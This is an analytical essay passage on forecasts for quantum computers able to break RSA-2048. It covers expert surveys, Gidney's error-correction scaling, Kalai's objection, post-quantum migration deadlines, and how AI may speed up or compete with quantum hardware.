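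The survey asked how likely it was that someone would build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. The time limit excludes some designs that could still break encryption, such as Oratomic's 102,000-atom version, which would need 97 days.

Each expert chose a band of probabilities, such as 30–70%. The "optimistic" average uses the top of each band and the "pessimistic" average the bottom, so the gap between 28% and 49% reflects the width of the bands. The experts disagreed by much more than that. Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports that 19 of the 26 put the ten-year chance above 5%, which leaves seven at 5% or less. Six put it above 70%. With only 26 experts, one person moving from the 5% level to the 30–70% band would raise the optimistic average by about 2.5 points.

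The optimistic average had risen by 15 points in a year, from about 34%. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gave that figure, along with a pessimistic average of about 19%. Some of the rise may come from a change in who answered, since 32 experts took part in 2024. Expectations have also fallen in the past, as the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances of a machine by the mid-2030s than the surveys that followed.

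The survey question did not mention AI. According to Ivezic, the experts cited Google's Willow chip, progress with neutral atoms and lower estimates of the qubits needed to break RSA. An expert who extrapolated from these trends would have unintentionally included some help from AI, because a neural network decoded Willow's best-known results. The survey closed before Oratomic published its AI-assisted design, so the experts could not take it into account.

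Other forecasts cover a similar range of dates. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) restated a 2023 forecast of a 50% chance that a secret machine would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance that a public one would do so by 2032. Bernstein warned against ignoring improvements in algorithms but did not estimate AI's share of them.

A study for the BSI, Germany's information security agency, forecast code-breaking machines "with high probability" within 16 years, according to a January 2025 message quoted by Bernstein (2025), in *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*. Ivezic summarises the study's estimate as 15 years, or possibly ten with advances in qLDPC codes. AI searches have since found many such codes, so AI could affect this forecast, which does not mention it. The company Project Eleven (2026) published a model with a baseline date of 2033 and a range from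 2030 to 2042.

### Factoring 15 and breaking RSA

Some of the earliest dates are for a demonstration that would have no practical use. In November 2025 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *Quantum Investment Bros* of a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the US presidential election of 2028. He explained that factoring 15 into 3 × 5 would be enough. He meant only that he was not confident it wouldn't happen.

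Factoring 15 takes a handful of logical qubits, while breaking RSA-2048 would take more than a thousand of them and billions of gates. Aaronson expected steady progress from the first task towards the second but did not know how fast it would be. He thought anyone nearly certain that quantum computers would break RSA-2048 within three to five years was too confident.

The next month, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Aaronson took company roadmaps for 2028 and 2029 more seriously, because several kinds of hardware had achieved two-qubit gates more than 99.9% accurate. He gave a stronger warning in April 2026 in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, reporting that trusted experts in hardware and error correction thought a machine able to break deployed encryption "ought to be possible by around 2029".

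That forecast is second-hand and uses the word "possible", which is weaker than "likely". Aaronson also admitted to being no expert on timing. *Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm* (Ivezic, 2026) quotes several passages from the post. Those passages mention AI only to note that quantum companies justify racing ahead with arguments that AI companies also use.

Aaronson's earlier post, *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*, made the main assumption explicit. He wrote that if hardware kept improving at its recent rate, it was hard to see why useful fault-tolerant machines would not arrive within a decade. This kind of forecast requires only that progress not slow down, without any speedup from AI.

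### Why a deadline can come before the machine

In March 2026, Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* set 2029 as the company's target for moving to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The announcement cited progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the resources needed for factoring. Cloudflare (2026), which secures a large part of the internet, adopted the same target in April. The US standards agency, NIST, had set a deadline of 2035.

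These dates are precautions. Mosca's rule for choosing one compares three periods. If data must stay secret for x years, changing the encryption takes y years and a code-breaking machine arrives in z years, some of the data is at risk whenever

x + y > z

An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists. A hospital that must keep its records private for ten years and needs five years to change its systems is therefore exposed if such a machine arrives within fifteen years. The experts in the 2025 survey thought an arrival within that time more likely than not. The hospital should start now even if it considers a machine in 2029 very unlikely.

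The change can wait longer for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. An attacker cannot use a quantum computer to forge one until the machine exists, so x is zero. Google nevertheless put signatures and other forms of authentication first. Cloudflare inferred that Google was worried about a machine as early as 2030, but Google's announcement gives no such forecast.

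Neither company mentions AI, but Cloudflare cites the AI-assisted Oratomic design as a reason for bringing its security deadline forward. AI has therefore already helped to change a deadline, although nobody has built the machine yet.

| Source | Date made | What it says | Kind of date | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 2023 | 50% chance of breaking RSA-2048 by 2029 in secret, or by 2032 in public | Forecast | Unstated |
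| BSI study's authors | January 2025 | Code-breaking machine highly probable within 16 years | Forecast | Unstated |
| Aaronson | November 2025 | "Live possibility" of factoring 15 with error correction by November 2028 | Small demonstration | Unstated |
| Mosca and Piani | March 2026 | 28–49% chance of breaking RSA-2048 in a day, within ten years | Forecast | Unstated |
| Google | March 2026 | Change its own encryption by 2029 | Precaution | Unstated |
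| Cloudflare | April 2026 | Change its own encryption by 2029 | Precaution | Indirect, through Oratomic |
| Aaronson | April 2026 | Code-breaking machine possible by around 2029 | Second-hand forecast | Unstated |
| Project Eleven | May 2026 | Code-breaking machine in 2033, with a range of 2030–2042 | Forecast | Unstated |

A future survey could ask each expert for two probabilities, one assuming AI keeps improving and one assuming researchers have only today's tools. The difference would show how much experts expect further AI progress to help, though it would still be an opinion.

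### Gidney's case for a sudden jump in quality

Very fast progress may be coming even without AI. Craig Gidney (2025) argues this in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, using the example of repetition codes, which can protect an ordinary bit stored on a quantum chip. In 2014 a code with nine qubits gave the bit a half-life of about 100 microseconds. The half-life reached 3 milliseconds with 21 qubits in 2021, 300 milliseconds with 51 qubits in 2023, and two hours with 59 qubits in 2024.

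Gidney explains this pattern with a simple model. The lifetime L of the stored bit is

L = Cλ^q

where q is the number of qubits, λ measures their quality and C is a constant. Suppose λ is 2 and the number of qubits doubles every year. Going from 8 qubits to 16 multiplies the lifetime by 256, going from 16 to 32 multiplies it by 65,536, and going from 32 to 64 multiplies it by 4.3 billion. Progress looks slow for years and then seems to explode, though the number of qubits has grown at the same rate throughout.

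In real machines, obstacles limit the lifetime until someone removes them. Radiation striking the chip limited the 2023 result, and a new junction design then raised the lifetime about ten-thousandfold. Gidney writes that without such obstacles, the lifetime would already have been too long to measure in 2023.

For the surface code, Gidney estimates that using four times as many physical qubits squares the logical error rate. Starting from one error in 1,000 rounds, the first fourfold increase would give one in a million and the second one in 10¹². This estimate is too optimistic for qubits of the quality Google measured in 2024. With their suppression factor of 2.14, reaching one in 10¹² takes about 82 times as many qubits as Willow's distance-7 patch, compared with 16 times in the estimate. If the number of qubits doubled every year, the difference would add a little over two years. Better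 qubits would shorten that delay. At the suppression factor Quantinuum measured on Helios, nine times as many qubits as in its distance-7 test would be enough.

Gidney expects poor qubit quality to stop being a barrier within five years. In a comment on Aaronson's December post, he gave a more than 90% chance that at least one group would reach one error per 10¹² logical Clifford gates before 2030. He lists the number of qubits and their speed as separate barriers, so a group could reach this error rate and still be far from a practical machine.

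Gidney does not mention AI, and the argument does not depend on it, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate. If logical errors fell a millionfold by 2029, AI might have helped, but Gidney's model predicts such a fall from more qubits of the same quality.

The size of an improvement can also be a misleading guide to how much time it saves. In the simple model, a laboratory with 38 qubits instead of 32 can store a bit 64 times longer. But if its number of qubits doubles every year, it would go from 32 to 38 in about three months anyway, so a 64-fold improvement due to AI could save only about three months.

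Researchers can separate the two effects for one component with a controlled comparison, such as running two decoders on the same recorded data. They can't do this for the whole field, because they can't run its progress twice, once with AI and once without.

### Kalai's objection

Gidney assumes in his model that engineers can keep removing whatever makes many qubits fail together. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that large quantum computers may be impossible because noise in highly entangled systems will be correlated in ways that error correction cannot overcome.

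Correlated errors matter because error correction relies on many errors rarely happening at once. Suppose each of four qubits fails once in 1,000 rounds. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10¹² rounds. If a shared cause strikes all four once in a million rounds, they fail together a million times as often. A larger code does not help if the shared cause affects the whole code.

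If Kalai is right, AI cannot bring a practical quantum computer closer. Faster research would only reveal the obstacle sooner, which could save money and teach physicists something important about nature.

Recent experiments count against this view but have not settled the question. Aaronson replied to a sceptical reader that tests with hundreds of qubits and thousands of operations had shown only familiar kinds of noise. Gidney answered that these tests might have missed a rarer, unexpected kind of failure, because ordinary failures were common enough to hide it.

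Quantinuum's October 2026 test was much more sensitive, but it ran for 580,000 rounds, so an extra fault that occurred once in a million rounds would have caused only 0.6 failures on average, too few to detect. Google's repetition codes are more sensitive still, but they guard against only one kind of error, and their correlated bursts of errors probably have an ordinary cause, radiation. Gidney would declare Kalai wrong if logical gates reached an error rate of one in 10¹², because any unexpected failures would then stand out.

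Doubts about the whole field continue. On 1 December 2026, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) pointed out in *Cryptopocalypse* that nobody had factored a number larger than 15 with a quantum computer and that today's machines do nothing useful. In *Before we start on quantum*, Aaronson (2026) had already compared this kind of argument to dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not produced even a tiny nuclear explosion.

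Gidney's model supports Aaronson's reply, since the factoring record could stay at 15 for years while the hardware improved. The record would therefore give little warning before quantum computers could factor much larger numbers. Error rates, gate counts and the number of working logical qubits are better measures of progress.

### What scientists report about their backlogs

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) includes a survey of 637 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. This fits Amdahl's law, in that faster thinking leaves more work waiting for experiments.

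Discovery can speed up even as the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to produce 10 ideas a month and test all of them. If AI helps it produce 20 and test 12, the backlog grows by 8 a month, but the laboratory is testing 20% more ideas. If the backlog shrinks, the laboratory may be running more experiments, or AI may have helped it discard weak ideas without testing them.

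Self-reports can show where scientists think work is piling up. They are weaker evidence of why it is piling up or how much a tool speeds up research, because a backlog can also grow when a laboratory loses staff or funding, and people may misjudge how much time a tool saves. The survey covers scientists generally, so its percentages may not apply to people who build quantum hardware.

### AI as a rival to quantum computers

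Advances in AI on ordinary computers could also make quantum computers matter less, even if the hardware succeeds, a possibility Aaronson raised in *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*. The main use at stake is simulating molecules and materials. A neural network can learn from accurate calculations or laboratory measurements and then quickly estimate the properties of a new molecule. If the estimate is good enough, a chemist does not need a quantum calculation.

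How much AI threatens demand for quantum computers depends on the type of calculation. A reader's comment on Aaronson's December post distinguishes between finding fixed properties, such as a molecule's lowest energy, and following how a system changes over time. Quantum computers have a strong theoretical advantage in following change over time, but most calculations of interest to industry are about fixed properties, where the advantage is less certain. AI would therefore compete most directly for the customers that quantum companies most want.

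However, a neural network needs reliable examples to train on. For some strongly entangled materials, ordinary computers cannot calculate accurate answers, and experiments may not measure the right property. A quantum computer could supply those examples. AI would then make each quantum calculation more valuable, because one set of results could help predict the properties of many other materials.

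As AI improves simulation on ordinary computers, it raises the standard a quantum computer has to beat to be practical. The first practical machine could therefore arrive later, even as the hardware gets better. Investors might also lose interest if AI took over the most profitable uses.

For now, AI competes less with quantum computers in code-breaking. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in a reasonable time, but nobody has proved that such a method cannot exist.

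### The December 2026 warnings about encryption

On 1 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Lynn (2026) reports in *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?* that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting encryption now in use. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cloudflare and three other companies supported the advice in a joint statement. Neither the agency nor the companies disclosed what the discoveries were or which systems they affected. US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

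The day before, *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) had discussed a separate result, a quantum algorithm that Anthropic's AI found for certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Some post-quantum encryption relies on these problems being hard. The algorithm apparently needs so many steps that it would be impractical even on a quantum computer that could run Shor's factoring method. The joint statement still recommended moving to NIST's post-quantum standards.

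These warnings are a reason to change encryption quickly, whatever happens to quantum hardware. They followed advances in mathematics, so they are not evidence that the hardware is arriving sooner. AI's work on cryptography could even weaken one motive for building quantum computers, because nobody would need one to break RSA if AI produced a practical way to do it on ordinary machines.
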